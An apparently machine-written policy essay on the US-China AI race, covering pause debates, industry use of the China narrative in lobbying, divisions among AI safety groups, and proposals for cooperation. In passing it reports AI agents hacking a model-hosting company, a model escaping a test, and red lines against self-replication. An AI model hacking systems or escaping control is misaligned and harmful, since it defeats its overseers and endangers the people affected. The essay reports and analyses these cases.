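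China is behind and short of chips, so at present it would probably lose a race to AGI. Following the leader costs less, and adopting AI pays off sooner. An American pause would change these incentives by giving China a chance to come first. Beijing can also change its mind quickly. Trivium notes that AI agents had become popular only a few months before planners wrote them into the Five-Year Plan, and it calls the speed of such responses "sometimes startling". Chinese companies that already want AGI would keep pursuing it unless the government stopped them.

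The most useful measure of the gap for a pause is how long China would need to reach today's American level. In July, Scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April. By that estimate, if American companies had stopped at Mythos Preview, their lead would have lasted less than a year, which is shorter than the delay Amodei hopes for.

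That estimate assumes Chinese progress would continue at the same pace, which is doubtful. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from America through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The more China depends on America, the less progress it could make during an American pause. Distillation can bring a company up to the level of the model it copies, but helps much less in going further. If the Americans stopped, Chinese developers would have to do original research with fewer chips than the Americans had used to get that far. Nobody has a good estimate of how long that would take.

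If China did start racing to build AGI, that would not show that it preferred a race to both countries stopping. It might be racing only because it expected the United States to race, as in a stag hunt. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give China a decisive advantage, but he thinks the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real.

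## Who benefits from the story of a race with China?

Many critics think Americans believe in a race to AGI partly because technology companies have spent years telling them about it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes that history, drawing on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer about an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

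The critics claim that companies use the story in lobbying, that the story is false, and that it weakens regulation. Each claim could be true without the others, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Contracts and investment

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* reports that when officials asked how he knew, he answered "I've heard things". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the project. One official who looked into it concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". There is no public sign that OpenAI got the money, and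 it turned to private investors. Microsoft alone put in $13 billion.

Scale AI, which supplies data and software for AI, did better, winning a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. Its chief executive at the time, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He and the software company Palantir wanted a bigger Pentagon budget for AI, and the department's request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But the Pentagon needed little persuading, since in 2019 the defense secretary was already using China's ambitions to urge technology companies to work with the military.

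The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that began "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan. The advertisement can't have won the big contract, which was already more than two years old, and its other effects are unknown. Scale had other ways of reaching the White House, since Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, used to be a managing director there.

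Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, "Situational Awareness", called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and electricity to beat China. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund of the same name, which Transformer puts at more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres. He did not ask the government to pay him anything, but the fund gains if the build-out happens, whoever pays for it. Much of it has happened, led by private companies, though the government project he predicted has not appeared.

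### Lighter rules

Mark Zuckerberg used competition with China as an argument against regulation in 2018, when the Senate called him to testify about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He described Chinese technology companies as "a real strategic and competitive threat". If the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Congress did not restrict facial recognition, but it passed few technology laws of any kind in those years, so concern about China may have had little to do with it.

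In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invoked competition with China to oppose SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. The firm paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and asking Californians to contact their assembly members. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were. A year later he signed a milder law that makes developers publish their safety plans.

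OpenAI's 2025 submission to the government on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, including in every proposal. The company wanted faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. The finished plan included the first two and did not address copyright. But Trump had ordered his officials to pursue AI dominance before OpenAI wrote to them, and he would probably have wanted data centres anyway.

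The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China on Facebook and television in 2025. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and let China "surge ahead". Supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI made the same argument, and the House of Representatives passed the ban that May. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

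Trump has since tried to get a similar result without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

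None of this is a statute. Colorado did replace its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. That is a gain for the companies, but other states were passing more AI rules, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### The 2026 elections

The most expensive attempt was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors. It supports a single set of light national rules that override state laws, and it promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

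*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that the plan came from the cryptocurrency industry, which had built a huge fund to punish its opponents and reward friends in both parties. But AI companies were divided. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a connected nonprofit, on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

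The two networks fought hardest over a June Democratic primary in New York. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain much of an ally from Bores's defeat.

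After that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs won the races they were always going to win, but most of the super PACs' combined spending in competitive races went to losers. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

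Leading the Future has not secured the national rulebook it wanted. Democrats will have a House majority from January, and one sponsor of the leading federal bill now wants to let stronger state laws stand. Warnings about China could do little to help an industry whose data centres were so unpopular that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day.

### Mutually assured deregulation

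Lobbying at home could also weaken safety rules abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", a belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any oversight could. A government that believes this drops its safeguards because it expects its rival to do the same, which gives the rival a reason to drop its own.

Suppose American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and both countries require three months of safety testing before release. If the United States drops its test, its lead grows to nine months. If China then does the same, the lead returns to six months, and both countries are releasing untested models. If only China drops its test, the lead shrinks to three months, so neither country wants to be the only one with rules.

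Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, rejects three assumptions that he thinks must all hold for the sacrifice to make sense: that the resulting lead will last, that regulation slows developers down a lot, and that racing without safeguards makes the country safer overall.

He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because although each advance spreads quickly, the leader keeps making new ones. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average since 2023.

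His case that regulation does little harm to competitiveness relies heavily on research into environmental rules, which has generally found small effects. Rules that make AI companies publish safety plans or report accidents could well have similarly small effects, but a year-long pause can't, because its purpose is to delay development.

Abiri is most convincing on the last assumption. If models can help a small group make a biological weapon, an American company that skips testing for this risk endangers Americans and does nothing to hold China back. His argument is a good answer to officials who want speed and few rules, but a weaker one to Amodei, who wants binding safety rules as well as a lead.

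There isn't much evidence yet for the "mutual" part. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. But that is only one remark, and China has kept its 2023 requirement that companies register public chatbots even though Washington deregulated. China's rules are, however, largely about controlling what chatbots say.

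### Does self-interest make the story false?

The evidence that companies use the race in lobbying is very strong, because most of it is their own testimony, advertisements and submissions. Transformer's main funder is a foundation with close links to Anthropic, so the magazine is also connected to one side of the industry. The magazine discloses this, and the quotations in its article are accurate regardless of its funding.

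Likewise, a company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but only checking can show whether the claim is false. Altman wanted money when he claimed there was a Chinese Manhattan Project, but the reason to reject his claim is that intelligence agencies looked for the project and found nothing. Zuckerberg had just as obvious a motive for warning about Chinese competitors, and his warning soon proved correct with TikTok.

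Some people also believed in the race, or in the ideas behind it, before they could profit from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about decisive strategic advantage at Oxford well before ChatGPT. Aschenbrenner published his essay before he started his fund. Anyone who sincerely expected AGI in 2027 would want to own chips and power stations, so we can't tell from his investments whether he believes in the race or is only promoting it for profit.

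Amodei is harder to judge. In 2017, four years before Anthropic existed, he warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* contrasts this warning with his later support for beating China. A cynic would say his opinion changed with his interests. He could reply that China's models had improved a lot since then. He has also never stopped warning about the danger he described in 2017.

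Companies also use the same story to argue for opposite policies. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted tighter controls. Anthropic wants them tighter. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would buy them. Commercial interest therefore explains quite well which policy a company attaches to the race, but it doesn't explain why people believe in the race. The Cairo Review's article, which opposes the controls, puts their cost to the chip industry and its suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss that large makes it unlikely that the industry invented the story for profit.

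Governments have their own reasons to tell the story of a race with China. A literature review by He and Heeks found that officials and policy commentators largely drive talk of an "AI cold war", because they see AI as central to national security and ideological competition. Critics in the same literature say the talk serves technology firms and defence contractors, which can also be true.

The events of September 2026 are the best test so far of whether the race is only a sales pitch by AI companies. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed. Fortune reported that Altman said a deal on AI development would win both countries' leaders the Nobel Peace Prize. Trump refused to slow down, saying "Whoever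 wins AI, wins," and called the companies' concerns a hoax. He still wanted to race after some of the race's best-known promoters supported a slowdown, which suggests that the race is more than their sales pitch.

But the industry was still divided. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells more chips if nobody slows down, dismissed the risks as overblown. David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from new rivals. He also said AI companies wanted a slowdown because they feared lawsuits if their products caused a damaging cyberattack. So supporters and opponents of racing can accuse each other of self-interest, which doesn't help anyone decide who is right about AI.

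Whether the story is false depends on which race the speaker means. Chinese companies compete with American ones in models, chips and robots, but the record does not show that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI. Lobbyists benefit from not saying which race they mean. A company can then cite good Chinese chatbots as a reason to escape safety rules, even though only a race for decisive power could justify taking that much risk.

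### How much has the story weakened regulation?

This is harder to establish, because nobody knows what American law would look like without China. Companies would still lobby against rules that cost them money, and many Republicans would still dislike regulation. The ten-year ban failed even though its supporters cited China, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly on other grounds.

The best evidence is that Trump cited the American lead over China as a reason for refusing a slowdown that the companies themselves had requested. It was probably not his only reason, since he also said that robots were not going to take over the world.

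Fear of a powerful rival can also lead to more regulation. Concern about China led the US to impose chip controls in October 2022 that were among the strictest rules any government had placed on the AI industry. In June 2026, the White House also used export control law to ban two models from the American company Anthropic for a couple of weeks, because it feared that people could get around their safeguards against hacking.

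That month Trump also signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a sharp change of policy. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that companies that had counted on a hands-off president were surprised. But the reviews are voluntary, and the government gained no power to block a launch (*Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, Tech Times, 2026).

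The story seems to have made it easier to restrict who can buy chips and harder to require American developers to make their models safe. The effect on safety rules is probably real in the White House but looks much weaker in the states. Congress may soon provide a clearer test. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the new members to want much stronger AI regulation, but any bill they pass will need to survive Trump's veto.

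## How did the dispute divide AI safety strategists and organisations?

People whose main concern is preventing an AI catastrophe also disagree about racing. In May 2023, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed the same statement as many of the critics who now oppose them. The one-sentence statement, from the Center for AI Safety, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

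### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a statement that was harder to agree on. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) says he invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did.

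Tegmark concluded that the AI safety community had split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think somebody will build superintelligence anyway, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should do it first. Camp B doesn't want anyone to race, because the result might be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal to everyone. He added that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines.

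Many readers on LessWrong replied that they belonged to neither camp. One wanted to try for global coordination and invest in safety in case that failed, but not to ask a fairly responsible developer to stop alone. Another thought the world was unprepared for superintelligence but that competition made development extremely hard to stop. A commenter who works at OpenAI refused to sign because nobody agrees on what superintelligence is and because a ban might drive its development into secrecy. Someone who had signed in 2023 objected to the demand for public support because they had lost faith in direct democracy after decades of living in California.

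Others thought that asking people which side they were on would make them more tribal. Tegmark's defenders answered that the 2023 statement had hidden a real conflict between people who wanted to build superintelligence and people who wanted to prevent it.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, divides the work, rather than the people, into two plans. One is to get countries to stop the race, and the other is to make superintelligence go well if the race continues. Anyone can support both, and someone who thinks a treaty is very unlikely can still say in public that it would be good. But one commenter thought the plans conflict, because politicians may conclude that the risk is manageable if hundreds of safety experts work only on technical problems.

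Tegmark's link between racing and self-regulation has not held up well. Amodei would be Camp A's best-known member, yet he wants binding rules, and in his November 2026 essay he proposes letting the government block even models that a company uses only internally. The camps still disagree about stopping, however. In the same essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Where the organisations stand

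micheljusten, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces the AI safety network to two main sources. One is the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong. The other is the foundation Open Philanthropy and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good.

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most pessimistic of the research organisations. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and two months later MIRI researchers drafted an international agreement to prevent superintelligence. PauseAI, which began organising protests in 2023, wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful systems. ControlAI, which lobbies politicians, proposed a 20-year ban on superintelligence in *A Narrow Path* (October 2024).

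A month before Tegmark attacked the entente, FLI's policy director, Brakel (2024), made the organisation's case for cooperating with China in *Panda vs. Eagle*. He argued that cooperation would serve American interests better than an arms race, since AGI might be uncontrollable and China might attack before it lost the race. He hoped that meetings between the two countries' safety experts could avoid the disputes over Taiwan and trade.

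The AI Futures Project wants to stop first and then negotiate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The American government would then push very hard for an international deal. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing, while their government tried to slow China down.

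The think tanks are harder to assign to a side because their researchers publish under their own names and often disagree. The word "entente" came from RAND, but RAND also helped publish Fearon's doubts about decisive advantage. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published Saif Khan's case for allied controls on chipmaking equipment in January 2021. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has worked on enforcement, including a 2023 study of chip smuggling into China.

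| Organisation | Racing to AGI | Chip controls | Talks with China | A halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Against | Brakel treats them as one of the countries' disputes | For | No superintelligence until it is safe and wanted |
| MIRI | Against | Would monitor AI chips in every country | Wants a treaty led by both countries | For |
| PauseAI and ControlAI | Against | Want limits on compute that bind everyone | Want a treaty | For |
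| AI Futures Project | Only if talks fail, and slowly | Would try to slow China if talks fail | For, after an American pause | Pause now |
| Center for AI Safety | Its director rejects a crash programme and prefers deterrence | Its director wants chips closely tracked | Its director wants rules to keep deterrence stable | Its director rejects a voluntary pause |
| Anthropic | Wants democracies to lead | Wants them tighter | For, while keeping the controls | Against, but wants to slow down |
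| RAND and CSET | No common view | Researchers at both helped make the case for them | No common view | No common view |
| IAPS | No common view | Works on enforcing them | Has advised on safe topics for expert talks | No common view |

The positions in the table don't fit into two camps. Anthropic and the AI Futures Project both want talks with China and would use pressure to slow it down, but they disagree about a pause. MIRI and Anthropic both want much closer control of chips, but MIRI wants it so that everyone can stop, while Anthropic wants it so that democracies stay ahead.

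Combining chip controls with talks also looks different to some observers in China. After Amodei's September essay, the Chinese newspaper Global Times quoted the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who said Amodei was openly trying to widen the American lead while admitting that he would need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, Stan reports. Neither remark shows that the combination is wrong, but Amodei will have to persuade people who hold these views.

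### Foundations, think tanks and the Biden White House

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

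CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford. He held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, where he hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university under a law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities. Transformer, drawing on a report in Wired, traces the October 2022 chip controls to Matheny, Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, another White House technology adviser from the same circle, who later joined Anthropic.

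Matheny went on to run RAND, where Open Philanthropy gave him at least $18.5 million to spend at his discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) lists the first $5.5 million. Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million, part of which Matheny used to set up a centre for China studies, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* lists a later grant of $2.5 million. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls".

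The foundation also paid for the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Two of Horizon's leaders had worked at CSET, and Matheny sat on its advisory board.

Critics see a conflict of interest because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which supports chip controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote that AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside" through such appointments. The Cairo Review complains instead that in 2021 and 2022 a general worry about the misuse of AI became a worry about China in particular.

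Buchanan says he has spent his entire career working to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe. He says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and his senior staff, and he notes that Trump has used the same law to hire AI experts. The foundation said Matheny's government record impressed it. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement" of Horizon's fellows, a statement the Daily Caller News Foundation repeats. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

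These connections are real and unusually dense, but they don't show that donors bought the policy. Anthropic had no product on sale when the rules came out in October 2022, and Matheny had left the White House four months earlier. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt had already recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. As the Washington Examiner itself says, donors often support people who already agree with them. The grants probably mattered because they paid for experts who took AGI seriously and were available when the White House wanted ideas about China. The foundation has kept supporting the policy, and in May 2025 it funded a project on enforcing chip controls at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2025).

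Funding doesn't predict a person's side very well either. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, led the $124 million investment round that launched Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz and Schmidt also invested. Coefficient Giving funds Transformer, even though the magazine has attacked the race story.

Some opponents of racing think AI safety funding is badly divided. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* estimates that far more of it goes to making a race safer than to stopping one, so even a donor who doubts that a treaty will happen might do more good by spending an extra dollar on one. The user who posted *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote there that most of the movement's money and influence was in Camp A, and that they no longer thought of themselves as an effective altruist. Another user replied with a poll in which 60% of 39 voters wanted to pause AI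 now, pause it at some threshold or never build AGI, while only 5% wanted to speed it up in a safe American laboratory. The first user answered that the voters included no large donors and nobody from the foundation, which is a fair objection because a poll of 39 forum users is weak evidence of who controls the money.

### Why similar fears lead to opposite plans

Differing estimates of the risk of losing control explain less of the divide than one might expect, because two people at the same company could agree that AI might kill everyone and still disagree about whether the company was acting responsibly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that got 170 million views. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, replied that Coxon was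 right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. But he also thought the company was trying its best (Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*).

The more important disagreement is over how long alignment will take. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, not the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. The American lead over China is much too short for that, so Lifland sees no safe plan without an international agreement.

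Lifland's group has tried to estimate how much time Amodei's measures would gain. Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to improve later ones. In the group's model, this delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's own trial of a 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress. Delaying one large training run by six weeks gains only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These are median results from very uncertain simulations, but they suggest that Amodei's measures would fall well short of even the one-year delay he wants.

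People also disagree about which institutions to trust with AI. Anyone who wants the United States to win has to trust somebody there to use the victory well. Tegmark would rather rely on binding law than on companies. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Lifland expects many disputed decisions if the government can block models, but he supports giving it that power because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks. Trump's refusal to slow down weakens Aschenbrenner's hope that Washington would manage the transition wisely, and it also makes an American pause less likely.

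Views of the Chinese state differ just as much. Amodei holds that the world must not let China win. In a 2024 article, Brakel found that Chinese officials and scientists disagreed about restraint, and judged that the cautious ones seemed to be winning for now. He cited a letter of praise from Xi to Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who has warned that AI could threaten humanity. The letter is weak evidence of what China would do in a race, but Brakel needed to show only that talks were worth trying.

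The last disagreement, over whether a halt is achievable, became much sharper in late 2026. In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger influential in the AI safety community, attacks the view that a careful company must stop on its own and raise awareness, with no plan for what happens if everyone else continues. He would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the most careful companies to pause together and use their lead to work on alignment, which a company can't do once it has given up its lead.

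Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a sensible unilateral pause would be conditional. The company would stop training more capable models, move staff to alignment and to improving its products, and resume training if no other company followed. It could define the pause to fit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. Irving also doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise a joint pause, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their competitors' actions, which companies seldom do.

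An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether a company that pauses would resume if nobody followed. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90% with a global pause, 60% in a race led by a careful company, and 40% in a race that the careful company has left. If the company keeps racing and a global pause still has a 10% chance of happening, the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is 63%. To match that, a company that stops for good would have to raise the chance of a global pause from 10% to 46%. If it instead resumes when nobody follows, and the lost time lowers the 60% to 55%, it would have to raise the chance of a global pause to only about 23%. Alexander's side of the argument about stopping for good is stronger, but a short conditional pause by a leading company looks like a much more reasonable gamble.

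### Who changed their minds

Alexander says that until about 2023 most of the community thought a global pause was very unlikely and prepared to manage a race. ChatGPT then made the public take AI seriously, and a pause began to look possible. He thinks this change was right but has gone too far, and that newer members now suspect any plan for managing a race is a trick to speed up AI.

Amodei changed his position more than any other company head. AI's faster self-improvement and the attack by OpenAI's agents persuaded him to ask for a slowdown, but he did not change his mind about China or about stopping. In November he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

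The AI Futures Project used to be known mainly for forecasting. Its scenario "AI 2027", published in April 2025, had one ending in which the race continues and one in which the leading American company slows down, and the project said it was recommending neither. By December 2026 it was recommending an immediate pause. In November it had sharply shortened its forecasts, and people who expect AI to replace the best researchers within a year see little time for measures that take longer than a pause.

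One commenter on Tegmark's post used to think "let's build it before someone evil" does, but changed sides after realising how hard alignment would be. They expect the attempt to stop the race to fail, and still work on alignment methods that the racing companies might be able to use.

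## What would the United States and China agree to?

Proposals for cooperation range from having the two governments report dangerous accidents to stopping work on superintelligence everywhere. The table lists them from least to most demanding.

| Proposal | What it requires or forbids | Who must act | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Tell the other side quickly | Governments, with facts from companies | A dangerous AI incident |
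| Shared safety research | Publish or jointly develop methods | Scientists, companies and testing bodies | Nothing, since the work is continuous |
| Red lines | Never build or use AI that crosses agreed limits | Developers, under national law | A model that comes close to a limit |
| Limits on pace | Slow the improvement of the best models | The leading developers | A "genuine security threat", which nobody has defined yet |
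| Tool AI only | Build controllable AI but no AGI | All developers | Always in force until someone can control AGI |
| A halt to superintelligence | No large training runs and no research towards superintelligence | Everyone, worldwide | Training compute above a fixed amount |

In September 2026, the China specialists Gewirtz and Sheehan wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries were not ready to slow down but still had plenty to talk about. They are most likely to agree to warnings and shared research, because these would not slow either country down.

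### Warning each other about incidents

Under an agreement on warnings, each government would tell the other when an AI system does something dangerous that could cross borders. Shortly before the September talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed an "AI red phone" for this purpose. The centre, a liberal think tank in Washington, also wanted American officials to brief the Chinese, and take their questions, on how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two governments have since begun work on an emergency channel, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

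The two governments would still have to agree on what counts as an incident. If only large losses count, a government would not have to report a model that escaped from a test and did little damage, even though the other side might learn a great deal from it. Earlier hotlines between the two countries have a mixed record.

Before the talks, American officials suggested a weaker arrangement in which companies in both countries would "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks that use AI. The Center for American Progress thought this was far from enough after that summer's incidents.

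### Research that rivals can share

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, made them better behaved and also much more useful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list four ways in which joint work could hurt a country:

- It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere.
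- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid.
- It could let the rival plant a backdoor or misuse shared equipment.

They then look for these dangers in four kinds of research.

| Kind of research | Why sharing may be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to confirm claims about AI | It can confirm facts that both sides already know | Inspectors learn about chips and security, or a hidden flaw lets one side fake compliance |
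| Protocols: standards for safety plans or incident reports | They write down common knowledge, and nobody touches the other side's systems | Governments push standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and testing software | Each side can see what the other does on a shared system | A rival uses the computers to build dangerous AI |
| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do | Measuring a model does not improve it | Tricks for getting the best out of a model in a test also work outside the test |

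Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. A method for proving how much compute a developer used needn't reveal how to build a better model. Sharing evaluation methods is riskier. Telling a model to "think step by step" raises its scores on many tests, and some developers have since put the instruction into their products. A country that shared a new technique like this would help its rival improve its models. The two sides could still share tests for bias or false statements, which reveal little about national security.

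The Center for American Progress is more generous and wants both governments to declare that all the latest research on alignment and control should be public. It thinks publishing might help the United States even if China did not reciprocate, because Americans are safer if Chinese models are under control. That is a good argument, especially if Chinese companies do expect to copy American safety methods, since they can't copy secret ones. But "all" is too broad, because some alignment methods mostly make a model more capable, and the two countries would have to exclude those.

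Scientists already do much of this work together. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sets out common research topics, including how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. People from Tsinghua University, Huawei and Microsoft contributed to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong suggests that scientists from both countries decide which abilities to test and what evidence to require before release, without exposing anyone's model.

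Official joint testing would be harder to organise. No single American agency is in charge of evaluating models, and China has a similar problem, as the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, go much further and propose a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive. Both countries would get the laboratory's most powerful systems at the same time, so neither would have to fear sudden defeat. Goldstein and Salib compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might accept those terms, but two runners at the starting line would both rather cancel the race.

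By the same reasoning, a country that is well ahead has less reason to cancel, and the United States leads by about six months. The joint laboratory would also have to stay ahead of all others to reassure both governments. It might prevent a war, but it would not delay an AGI that nobody can control.

### The scientists' red lines

The best-known red lines come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, founded the series with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five limits in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

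1. An AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
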